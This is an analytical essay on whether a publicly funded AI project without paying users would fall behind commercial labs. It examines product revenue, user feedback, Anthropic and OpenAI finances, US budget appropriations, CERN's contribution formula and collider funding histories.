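# Loss of revenue and user feedback for an AI project without commercial deployment

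## Why an AI project might need paying users

Private companies build most of the leading AI models and sell access to them. Part of the revenue funds the next model. Sales also give the companies records of what customers asked, what the model answered, and whether customers kept the answer or tried again. Some governments and researchers would like a public project, owned or directed by one or more states, and some versions of it would sell nothing. One objection is that such a project would fall behind the companies because it would lack both the revenue and the user feedback.

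Suppose two developers start on the same day with equally good models and staff and the same number of chips, but only one may sell to the public. After a year, that developer has logs of millions of real requests and either revenue or investors who expect it. The other has government funding and tests written by its own staff, but it can use all its chips for research because it has no customers to serve. Which developer has the better model after a year, and is the gap wider after five years?

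Europe may soon have an AI project without paying users. In December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, which pools public computing capacity and private investment in a new research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory is a non-profit with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding exceeds €1 billion and that work will start in the second quarter of 2027. A non-profit can charge for what it makes, so the laboratory may still have customers.

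### How developers make a model, and where users come in

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a model into stages. Developers first gather and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computing power used to train or run models is usually called compute.

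Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and solves tasks, as developers reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. People can judge the outputs by saying which answers they prefer, or a program can check whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. According to the Report, this stage needs a moderate amount of compute and a great deal of labour.

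Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Newer models work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which makes each request more expensive to serve.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of inference rises with the number of users. The memo, which argues for a joint project of mid-sized powers, projects that the price of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the price of a leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These prices are for a single run and a single cluster, and a leading lab may pay for several in a year.

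Paying users help cover the fixed cost of a new model if each pays more than they cost to serve. If the fixed cost is F, and each of n users pays p and costs c to serve, a seller recovers the cost of the model when n × (p − c) is at least F. At a margin of $100 a year per user, 66 million users would cover the $6.6 billion run in one year. A public project that gives access away spends F + n × c, so every additional user adds to its costs.

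User data comes in at the last stage, once a model is in service. The *Report* explains that developers often gather and analyse user feedback at this stage, track the system's performance and correct faults, mostly through further fine-tuning, which avoids repeating pre-training. Usage data is the broad term for records of what people ask, what the model answers and what they do next. User feedback is the part that shows whether the answer was good, such as a rating, a complaint or an edit the user kept. Deployment experience is broader still and includes whatever the developer learns from running the model. For example, an engineer might learn how users get around a model's safeguards, which is valuable even if no record of it is used in training.

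### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the case against a project without customers runs like this:

1. Frontier models need compute on a scale that product revenue helps to pay for.
2. Usage data and deployment experience improve models in ways that are hard to replace.
3. Money and data reinforce each other. A better model draws more users, whose payments and feedback make the next model better. This is the feedback loop.
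4. A public project would be barred from selling products, or would sell them badly.
5. So a public project falls behind private labs.

The argument can hold even if one of its premises is false. If a public project has no proper product, a shortage of either money or data would be enough to handicap it. The feedback loop determines whether that handicap grows or stays the same size. Refuting the loop would therefore show only that the project might trail by a steady distance, not that it would keep up.

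*Pathways to AGI* (2026) found that projects that branched off from the main line of AI development succeeded when they could align with a commercial opportunity. They stalled when they had slower feedback cycles, or needed long-term institutional protection or public coordination. This is some evidence that an AI project might need paying users, but projects of this kind tend to lack several things at once, so we can't tell from the pattern which shortage made them stall. The paper also warns against treating product success as proof that the dominant labs are the only credible route.

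**Money.** It is not enough to show that private labs spend their revenue on compute. Companies spend what they have. The premise needs the further claim that a government would not put up a similar sum, as dependably, for as many years. How plausible that is depends on the size of the sum, and here the estimates are far apart. If the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Abecassis and colleagues assume continued to 2030, a leading run would cost about $38 billion. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research organisation, has the largest run at $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A coalition of rich states could find $38 billion if it badly wanted to. It is hard to imagine a legislature voting $1 trillion for a single training run, and Forethought expects political difficulty too. Even the lower path is steep for the new European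 laboratory: a leading run in 2027, the year it is due to open, would cost $2.8 billion on the memo's projection. (The comparison is rough, since the laboratory will also have the use of public machines.)

**Data.** The right comparison is between a model whose developer had users and a similar model whose developer had the best available substitutes. Comparing against a developer with no substitutes would overstate the value of having users. The *Report* describes a shift towards synthetic data, which algorithms generate, and where a task has a right answer, developers can check outputs automatically without customers. Abecassis and colleagues add that the most expensive data comes from expert labelling, which member states could commission together. However, the *Report* also describes an "evaluation gap": tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be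 in practice. Chatham House, the London policy institute, similarly says that some safety risks only become apparent once a particular application is in use. The substitutes seem to me strongest for mathematics and code, and weakest for finding what the developer has failed to think of.

Suppose a developer has a lead of size g in one generation of models. The extra users it attracts add k × g to the lead in the next generation, while imitation removes d × g. After t generations the lead is g × (1 + k − d)^t. It grows if k is larger than d and shrinks if k is smaller, so showing that users help is not enough to show that the lead will last. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, notes that so many people move between AI companies and countries that secrets are difficult to keep. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.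 According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distillation spreads capabilities even from closed models but cannot directly push the frontier forward. A project without users could therefore use distillation to follow the leading developers, but not to take the lead.

The fourth premise combines the claim that a public project would be barred from selling with the claim that it would sell badly. The first depends on law and politics, and the project's founders could decide to allow sales. The evidence for the second has to come from how state enterprises have done in comparable markets. Both claims also leave out the possibility that someone else does the selling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a joint project could transfer its trained model to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country.

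Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion that the public project will fall behind follows only if the handicap outweighs the project's advantages. Abecassis and colleagues count among these that it has no duty to pursue short-term profit or market share, and so can put its resources where they most improve capability. They also argue that a partnership can be worth having without leading the field. If so, what matters is how far behind the project is and how much harm that lag does, which depends on the use. A six-month-old model may be good enough for processing permits but a poor defence against an attacker with a new one.

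### Forbidden to sell, bad at selling, or alone in the field

People who argue about public projects often have different situations in mind, and an answer that works for one can fail for another.

An AI project barred by law from selling its services loses all its revenue, but it can still have users. It could offer its model free to civil servants, scientists or the whole public, collect their feedback, and have the treasury pay for inference. Its weakness is that it would depend entirely on an appropriation, the legislature's authorization to spend public money.

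A project that is allowed to sell its product but sells it badly gets some revenue and feedback. It could still end up worse off than one that sells nothing, because it has to devote staff and chips to a product that earns little. The feedback may also mislead it. If the main users are officials whose employer chose the tool for them, the project learns mostly about officials and little about people who chose other tools.

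A project with a legal monopoly on frontier training is in a different position. Forethought outlines one modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, in which member countries ban frontier training runs outside the project, hold equity in it and contract the development out to one or more companies. The project then has no rivals within the membership, so it can fall behind there only relative to where competing companies would have been by now. Nobody can observe that directly, which makes a monopoly's slow progress hard to detect.

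Progress could still be slower, and Forethought lists reduced innovation among the disadvantages relative to regulated private enterprise. Some slowness is deliberate, since Forethought's note and Brundage both argue for a single leading project partly so that it can take its time over safety. But delay caused by a lack of user feedback doesn't bring the benefits of pausing to test a model, and the developer may know less about how its model fails.

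A monopoly that sells nothing would still cost taxpayers money, while one that does sell could be very well funded because it has no competitors. It is free of rivals only as far as the ban on other projects can be enforced. Forethought proposes excluding countries that keep training frontier models from AI-related trade, and the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes restricting chip imports. If a determined outsider trains frontier models anyway, the project is back in a race, and the five-step argument applies to it again.

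### What "CERN for AI" leaves open

Many of these proposals go by the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, which is funded by its member states. The name gives little indication of whether a project would have products. Chatham House discusses a body for safety research that would probably not control the most capable systems, so the argument about customers hardly applies to it. The Future of Life Institute uses the name for a facility that centralises frontier training. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes an institution that would begin with open models but could later license them and eventually serve customers through its own product team.

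Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ in what they mean by the term. A reply beneath *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, which its author wrote with Claude, cites a Simon Institute count of 14 proposals and 3 existing projects under that label, but this count is second-hand. Brundage's version would become the world's leading AI developer. He lists commercialisation among the details the label leaves unspecified and calls it a key question, but leaves it for the reader to answer.

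## How product revenue pays for computing power

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, took in $17 billion from July to September 2026, about twelve times as much as in the same months of 2025. It was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and American law requires a company to file its finances publicly before doing so. The filing lets outsiders see how a lab's revenue from customers pays for chips. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not yet published such a filing, so its figures come from press reports.

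### Where a dollar of sales goes

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Metered customers pay by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. A smaller part of revenue comes from subscriptions. The gross margin is what remains of the price after subtracting the cost of serving the customer.

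Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter bill for compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion, or 58 cents of each dollar of sales. That left $7.1 billion, and other costs of $7.6 billion turned it into an operating loss of $567 million. Some of those other costs took no cash. Anthropic paid $1.1 billion of its staff bill in shares, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, lists $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without share-based pay and the charitable charges, the company made a profit equal to 15% of revenue, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). (The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert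 into shares, which became more valuable as Anthropic did.)

The $9.9 billion presumably covers training as well as serving, so it doesn't give the gross margin directly. But even if all of it had gone to serving customers, 42 cents of each dollar of revenue would have remained after compute. The second-quarter figure is 52 cents. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, had estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. Either that estimate was too low, or serving customers involves large costs besides compute, perhaps including the share that cloud companies keep when they resell the model.

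In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Investors covered the difference. By the first half of 2026, the business was bringing in $3.9 billion more cash than it used, after paying for its compute.

By a rough calculation, customers had paid for about two-thirds of everything Anthropic had spent by the end of June 2026. On Parekh's figures, the company had raised $141.1 billion from outside and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used about $9 billion of outside money since its founding. Its revenue from 2023 onwards came to about $21 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives a lower cash figure of $122 billion, which would reduce the customers' share to a little over half. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the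 company "has spent very little money".

OpenAI is in a different position. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than in the second, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, as Dina reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, so customers covered slightly less than half of its costs. In 2025 they covered even less. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. (The two labs' revenues are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.)

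OpenAI has stayed at the frontier throughout, so a lab can evidently do this while its customers pay less than half the bill, if someone else pays the rest. For a public project, the questions are why investors were willing to pay and whether they would have done so without the sales.

### How sales attract larger sums

Investors in an AI lab buy a share of profits that may not arrive for years. Sales growth is some of the best evidence that those profits will arrive, because it shows that customers are willing to pay for the product. In Anthropic's filing, the number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in twelve months. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year before.

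Investors pay a high price for such growth. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at about 40 times its sales of the past twelve months. At that ratio, an extra $1 billion of yearly sales adds $40 billion to the company's value, so selling a twelfth of its shares would raise about $3.3 billion more. The same $1 billion of sales would leave only $440 million after serving costs at PitchBook's margin. As long as the ratio holds, the extra sales therefore help the company raise more from investors than it earns from the sales themselves.

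The share sale in November followed this pattern on a very large scale. On 17 November, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A day later, it set the price at $83 and enlarged the offer to 980 million shares, 956 million of them its own (Anthropic, 2026). Its own shares brought in about $79 billion before fees. The banks then used an option to buy more, which added about $12 billion. Reuters puts the whole offering at $93.5 billion, but about $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders. Dina (2026) uses a wider count in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*.

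In the first half of 2026, even before the offering, Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in outside capital, about 28 times the cash its operations produced.

Suppliers also advance money, though less visibly. By Tully's account, Anthropic's own capital spending in the first half was only $482 million. It could be that low because Anthropic rented its compute. Usually the cloud company buys and installs the chips and other equipment, which make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, and the lab commits to renting them for years. Anthropic's commitments now total about $895 billion over two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Suppliers would be unlikely to accept such commitments from a company with no sales and no state backing.

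In one recent deal, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will fund a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion lease if Anthropic stops paying, so the lenders are relying on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's future sales. A government could offer the same guarantee for a public project, which would let the project lease chips without having customers, but taxpayers would carry the risk.

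### Companies that pay from other businesses

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earn most of their income from advertising and can spend it on AI long before any AI product covers its costs. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can match this source of money. Alphabet plans up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026 and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of this goes on frontier models, since the same data centres also run search, advertising and, in Alphabet's case, a cloud business.

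These two companies are the best private counterexample to the claim that frontier compute needs product revenue. Their AI researchers depend on a budget that management sets from other income, much as researchers in a public project would depend on a treasury. However, The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the building boom has pushed both companies into negative free cash flow, meaning they now spend more on operations and construction combined than they take in. They have to cover the difference from savings or borrowing, and lenders will want a return.

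### Ten billion in sales against ten billion in grants

Comparing a lab's revenue with a public project's budget overstates how much money the lab has left to spend, because some of its revenue goes to serving customers. The table compares $10 billion of revenue with $10 billion of public funding. Both margins are assumptions. The 44% figure is PitchBook's estimate for Anthropic, and the 70% figure is a guess at what a more efficient seller might achieve.

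| | Sales, 44% margin (assumed) | Sales, 70% margin (assumed) | Grant, no users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money received | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost of serving users | $5.6 billion | $3 billion | $0 |
| Left for research and training | $4.4 billion | $7 billion | $10 billion |

A grant of $4.4 billion to $7 billion would therefore fund as much research as $10 billion of sales. The grant needed is probably smaller, because a company that sells products also pays for salespeople, advertising and product engineers.

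At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic sells about $68 billion a year. On the same assumptions, a government grant of $30 billion to $47 billion a year would match the revenue left after serving costs. Even $30 billion would pay for four of the leading training runs that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028, and it is many times the initial funding of the European Future AI Initiative.

The project might also get more compute for its money by signing long contracts. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts, and it attributes its operating loss mainly to this. A lab that sells by the token can't know far ahead how many chips its customers will need, but a research project can plan its own use and commit to a long contract if its budget lasts as long as the contract.

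However, the project loses the advantage in the last column if it offers its model free to as many people as the seller serves, at the same cost per answer. It then also spends $5.6 billion or $3 billion on serving them, and has the same amount left for research as the seller. With a given grant, a project can keep all its chips for research or use some to get feedback, so answering the objection that it lacks data strengthens the objection that it lacks money.

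The table also leaves out growth. A year earlier, Anthropic's sales ran at about $5.5 billion a year, which at a 44% margin left $2.4 billion for research. A government grant matching that amount would have had to rise to $30 billion within twelve months to keep pace, and budgets rarely grow that fast outside wartime. The table omits investment too. In the first half of 2026, investors supplied Anthropic with almost $7 for every dollar of sales. Much of that money is still unspent, but it will pay for compute in the years when a public project would be trying to catch up.

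### How the money could dry up

Price competition can reduce revenue. Bloomberg credits OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter partly to aggressive price cuts, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is under 4% of its sales, so price competition has not yet done much damage. But Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% over the same period, and its revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72. Price competition helps a project without customers because it leaves rivals with less revenue to spend on training.

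Labs can also spend their revenue on the next training run without gaining a lasting lead. If every lab spends its margin on a larger model, none of them gains on the others, and they all need still more money the following year. This does not help the public project, because the labs' models still get better and the project has to match them.

Investors can also lose interest quickly. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), and Reuters reports doubts about whether AI spending will pay off soon enough. Anthropic's shares peaked at $115 after their debut on 19 November and were below the $83 offer price five days later, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). They had recovered to $91.88 by 4 December,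 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

A company keeps the money it has raised even if its share price falls. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale added about $92 billion before fees. Together these would cover its third-quarter compute bill for about six years with no revenue, but the bill will not stay at that level. Tully counts $630 billion in seven large contracts and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount, so it must pay for that capacity whether or not customers want it. A long slump in the share price would make the next share sale harder and shares less attractive as pay.

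OpenAI is more exposed. Its losses exceed its sales, and it may not list its shares until next year. Its sales figures have also proved unreliable. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October the company gave its annualised revenue, an estimate of a year's sales at the current pace, as about $50 billion, which was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. If investors advance several dollars for each dollar of sales, an error of that size can leave the company unable to afford a great deal of compute.

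Trouble at one company could spread to others, because the same firms are often each other's suppliers, customers, lenders and shareholders. The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. If lenders lent less, the cloud companies would build less, and even labs with healthy sales would find it harder to rent new capacity from them.

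Such a slump would probably slow the private labs and make chips cheaper to rent. A public project could then narrow its gap with them without selling anything, provided its own budget was not cut too.

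## Annual appropriations and other public money for frontier computing

Legislators approve most public budgets one year at a time, so a public project would have to secure its funding repeatedly. In the United States, many officials and legislators review a funding request before any money can be spent on chips. CERN's members instead pay shares set by a formula.

### From request to payment in Washington

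Suppose an American agency wants to buy a cluster of AI chips. It normally needs an authorization first, a law that sets up the programme and says what it may do. An authorization provides no money. That takes an appropriation, and work on the request begins about 18 months before the fiscal year it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025). The steps are:

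1. In spring, the White House budget office tells agencies how to prepare their requests.
2. Agencies usually send these in by September. The budget office reviews them, often changes the amounts, and the president submits a single budget to Congress, in theory by the first Monday in February.
3. Congress turns the budget into 12 spending bills, which it is supposed to pass before the fiscal year starts on 1 October.
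4. Once a bill is law, the budget office releases the money in portions. Only then can the agency sign contracts, and the Treasury pays as the bills come in.

Congress passed only 25 of 330 regular spending acts on time, by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, between fiscal years 1997 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* (2025). It usually finished in December or March. In the meantime it passes stopgap funding laws called continuing resolutions. The Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) reports at least one in all but three of the past 49 fiscal years, and since 1998 they have run for an average of 118 days a year.

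A stopgap spending bill usually lets an agency spend at last year's rate but forbids it to start anything new. If a project received $10 billion last year and Congress means to give it $20 billion this year, a 118-day stopgap would leave it $3.2 billion short. It may get that money later, but it would order its chips four months late. In four of the years since 2007, Congress funded most or all of the government this way for the whole year, which would leave the same project $10 billion short. A new project would get nothing until the regular bill passed. Before fiscal 2018, the Defense Department expected the ban on new starts to delay about 75 weapons programmes.

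Congress can write exceptions into a stopgap funding bill for programmes it cares about. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the current stopgap runs until 11 December 2026, and that the White House has asked Congress to include extra money for the Golden Dome missile defence system in the next one. Congress could make a similar exception for a favoured AI project.

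If even the stopgap lapses, the agency has to suspend all nonessential work. This has happened twice in 2026, and the second lapse closed parts of the Department of Homeland Security for 76 days. The Centre for Future Generations puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so a cluster idle for 76 days would lose about 5% of its useful life. The project could avoid this if it had money left from earlier years that it was still allowed to spend.

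The 18 months of preparation and the average stopgap add up to about 22 months between the first planning and the new money. Abecassis and colleagues, in their memo on multinational AI development, project that the price of a leading chip cluster will almost double every year until 2028. At that rate, the price would more than triple in 22 months, so an agency that asked for the price of a leading cluster at the start could buy less than a third of one at the end. The agency could ask for the future price instead, but it would have to defend a request for three times the current price based on a forecast. Private labs can buy much faster, as Anthropic did with its short-term contracts.

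### Contributions by formula at CERN

CERN has no taxpayers of its own and sells almost nothing. Its member states divide the budget according to their national incomes. For 2011, it averaged each country's net national income over three years, with weights, and converted the result into Swiss francs, as CERN's *Scale of contributions for 2011* explains. A country with average income Y then pays B × Y / T, where B is the budget and T is the total income of all the members. CERN revised the method in December 2025, but contributions still come out as percentages of a common budget. (Intelsat tied members' capital shares to how much they used its satellites.)

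For 2026, CERN lists contributions of CHF 1.23 billion from member states and another CHF 44 million from associate members. Among member states, Germany pays the most, at CHF 252 million (20.4%), and Estonia pays the least, at CHF 2.1 million.

CERN's budget follows a short, regular calendar. In June 2026, its governing Council approved the draft budget and members' shares for 2027, according to *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026). For the 2011 contributions, CERN sent out bills on 17 December for payment in January, according to its *Barème des contributions pour 2011*. If CERN keeps to that timetable, about seven months pass between approval and payment. The Council also discussed a plan for 2027 to 2031, but it only "took note" of the money for those years. The stability of CERN's funding comes mostly from its treaty, under which members commit to paying for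 at least seven years before they may leave, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

However, the formula determines only how members split a budget. They still have to agree on its size, and agreeing on a large increase takes years. CERN's members endorsed a larger collider in May 2026 and hope to be able to decide by 2028 whether to build it, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). A treaty body for AI could therefore have a dependable budget that is too small and spend two years or more deciding whether to raise it.

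### How much governments have spent

The Centre for Future Generations estimates that its proposed European institution would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The organisation's *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* notes that the total equals a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. If countries contributed in the same proportions as they do to CERN, Germany would owe about €2.2 billion a year, roughly eight times what it pays CERN.

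The two American projects people most often cite as models, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, were larger relative to the economy. Each took 0.4% of national output in its peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That was 1% of federal spending for Manhattan and 2.2% for Apollo.

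| | One year of money |
|---|---|
| CERN, contributions for 2026 | $1.6 billion |
| Proposed European institution, yearly average | $12–14 billion |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, at its third-quarter 2026 rate | $40 billion |
| 0.4% of US output today (Manhattan or Apollo at peak) | $125 billion |
| All US federal research and development, 2026 request | $181 billion |
| Alphabet's capital spending, 2026 plan | up to $205 billion |

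These conversions assume $1.25 to the franc, $1.17 to the euro and a US economy of about $31 trillion. The federal research figure comes from the Congressional Research Service. Alphabet's spending covers much more than frontier models, so Anthropic is the fairer comparison for a public lab.

Anthropic spends more on compute and infrastructure in about two weeks than CERN's budget for a year. Three years of funding under the European proposal would cover roughly one year of Anthropic's spending. But an American project on the scale of Apollo could cover it three times over, so there is a precedent for public spending that would match that of at least one frontier lab at today's prices.

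Chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than most scientific equipment, such as colliders, which can be used for decades. If chips and other equipment make up 80% of the €25 billion for data centres and last four years, replacing them would cost €5 billion a year, even if the project never grew. This is more than three times CERN's annual budget.

### Two colliders that went over budget

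The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator in Texas, designed for a circular tunnel about 52 miles around. American physicists called for it in 1983, and early cost estimates were roughly $6 billion over ten years, as the physicist Weinberg (1995) recalls. In 1993, the energy secretary told Congress it would cost a little under $11 billion.

On 24 June 1993, the House voted 280 to 150 to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider (AIP, *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider*, 1993). The Senate was more supportive. Members of the two chambers met to settle the difference, excluded the collider's critics and restored its full funding, but the House rejected the deal. A second meeting ended the project on 21 October, after the federal government and Texas had spent more than $2 billion.

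The American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993), published days later, finds little sign that Congress thought the collider's science was bad. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the opposition, called it good science that the country could not afford. The project's managers could not account accurately for their spending, and foreign governments had contributed little. Many new members had won their seats by promising to cut the deficit, and 81 of the 113 new members who voted opposed the collider. The project had also lost one of its strongest supporters, President George H. W. Bush of Texas, in the 1992 election.

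CERN's Large Hadron Collider ran into similar trouble but survived. Its cost rose by about half, from an estimated CHF 2.8 billion in 1996 to more than CHF 4.3 billion in 2009, according to the historians Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb in *Tunnel Visions* (2015). The CERN Council, which represents the members' science ministries and usually decides by consensus, dealt with a large overrun that came to light in 2001. No parliamentary committee could summon the project's manager to testify, and there was no yearly vote on whether to cancel it.

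CERN could also borrow. In December 2002, the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lender, provided €300 million to finish the Large Hadron Collider, as the CERN Council had foreseen when it approved the project in 1996 (CERN, 2002). *Large Hadron Project, CERN* (EIB, 2002) lists a total cost of €2.5 billion, so the loan covered about 12%. CERN was also seeking short-term loans from commercial banks, according to Times Higher Education. It had no customers, so its lenders presumably expected repayment from its members' future contributions.

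Riordan and colleagues give several other reasons for the different outcomes. CERN built on an existing site with an experienced team, while the Americans had to assemble everything from scratch. More than 20 countries had committed money to CERN's collider, which was also smaller and had a less severe overrun. With only two colliders to compare, it is hard to tell how much the yearly votes mattered.

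The International Space Station faced the same Congress in the same year as the collider. AIP notes that the station had many of the collider's problems but supported far more jobs, spread more widely across the country, and Congress kept funding it. So a project can survive yearly votes if enough legislators would lose something if it were cancelled. An AI project would probably be more like the collider, since a data centre employs few people once it is built and a large cluster sits in one or a few places.

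The European collider kept its funding through patient negotiation, and its serious delays did little lasting harm because nobody else was building a comparable machine after 1993. A public AI project could keep its funding the same way and still finish years behind private labs.

### Money that does not wait for a yearly vote

Some American spending laws are permanent and others cover several years, according to CBPP's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*. An AI project could use several existing funding arrangements, though most require either an unusually generous legislature or paying customers.

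**Multi-year and advance appropriations.** With a multi-year appropriation, Congress votes a sum once and gives the agency several years to commit it. A project with $40 billion for four years could sign a four-year chip contract on its first day. With an advance appropriation, Congress votes money that becomes available in a later fiscal year. Veterans' hospitals receive much of their funding this way, so they can stay open when other spending bills are late. Both arrangements protect a project from delay, but a later Congress can take back money the agency has not committed.

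An agency with a revolving fund puts the fees it collects into the fund and spends them without a new appropriation. The Bonneville Power Administration, which sells electricity from federal dams in the north-western United States, has such a fund. Like a company's revenue, a revolving fund grows with demand, but it depends on paying customers. A public AI project could charge other government agencies for its models, but those agencies would pay from their own yearly appropriations, so a late budget could still reduce the project's income.

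**Borrowing authority.** The Tennessee Valley Authority is a federal corporation that supplies electricity in the south-eastern United States. In 1959, Congress allowed it to sell bonds to investors and repay them from electricity sales, which lets it build a power station before the station earns anything. The federal government does not guarantee the bonds. Congress limits how much the Authority can owe at once. The limit was initially $750 million and has been $30 billion since 1979.

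An AI project would have to repay its debts much faster than a power station would, because a chip has about four years to earn back its cost, while a power station can earn money for 40. A project that sold nothing could borrow only against a promise of public money, as CERN did. Lenders would then want to know how firm that promise was, so yearly votes on funding would still be a problem.

A government can promise to buy a product before anyone has made it, if the product meets a set standard. In 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for medicines against biological and other attacks, so that companies would develop drugs that had no ordinary market. Congress later moved part of the money to other uses. For AI, a government could promise to buy a set amount of computing each year, and a supplier could borrow against that promise to build the data centre. American law generally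 stops an agency from promising money that Congress has not yet provided, so a long contract needs either the full sum in advance or special permission.

Congress can also add money during the year through a supplemental appropriation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* lists alongside regular and stopgap funding. This would help if chip prices jumped or a rival made a sudden advance, but it requires another vote, which the project cannot count on winning.

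A multi-year appropriation seems the best of these options for a project without customers, because it doesn't depend on sales and can last as long as a generation of chips. The project would still have to ask again, for a larger sum, when the chips wore out.

### A flat grant against growing sales

Suppose a public project receives $30 billion a year and has no users to serve. A private lab starts with $10 billion of sales and keeps 44% after serving its customers, the margin that PitchBook estimated for Anthropic. Its sales grow by 50% a year, which is cautious by recent standards, since Anthropic's sales grew by 47% in a single quarter. This comparison excludes investors' money.

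| Year | Private lab, left after serving customers | Private lab, total so far | Public project, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.4 billion | $4 billion | $30 billion |
| 3 | $9.9 billion | $21 billion | $90 billion |
| 5 | $22.3 billion | $58 billion | $150 billion |
| 6 | $33.4 billion | $91 billion | $180 billion |
| 7 | $50.1 billion | $142 billion | $210 billion |
| 9 | $112.8 billion | $330 billion | $270 billion |

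The private lab has more to spend each year from year 6, but its total spending passes the public project's only in year 9. Neither date marks exactly when the lab has more computing power, because chips from year 1 are of little use by year 7. If both spend everything on chips that last four years, the lab has spent more on working chips from year 7. It would overtake the public project in computing power somewhat earlier, since later chips do more work for the same money.

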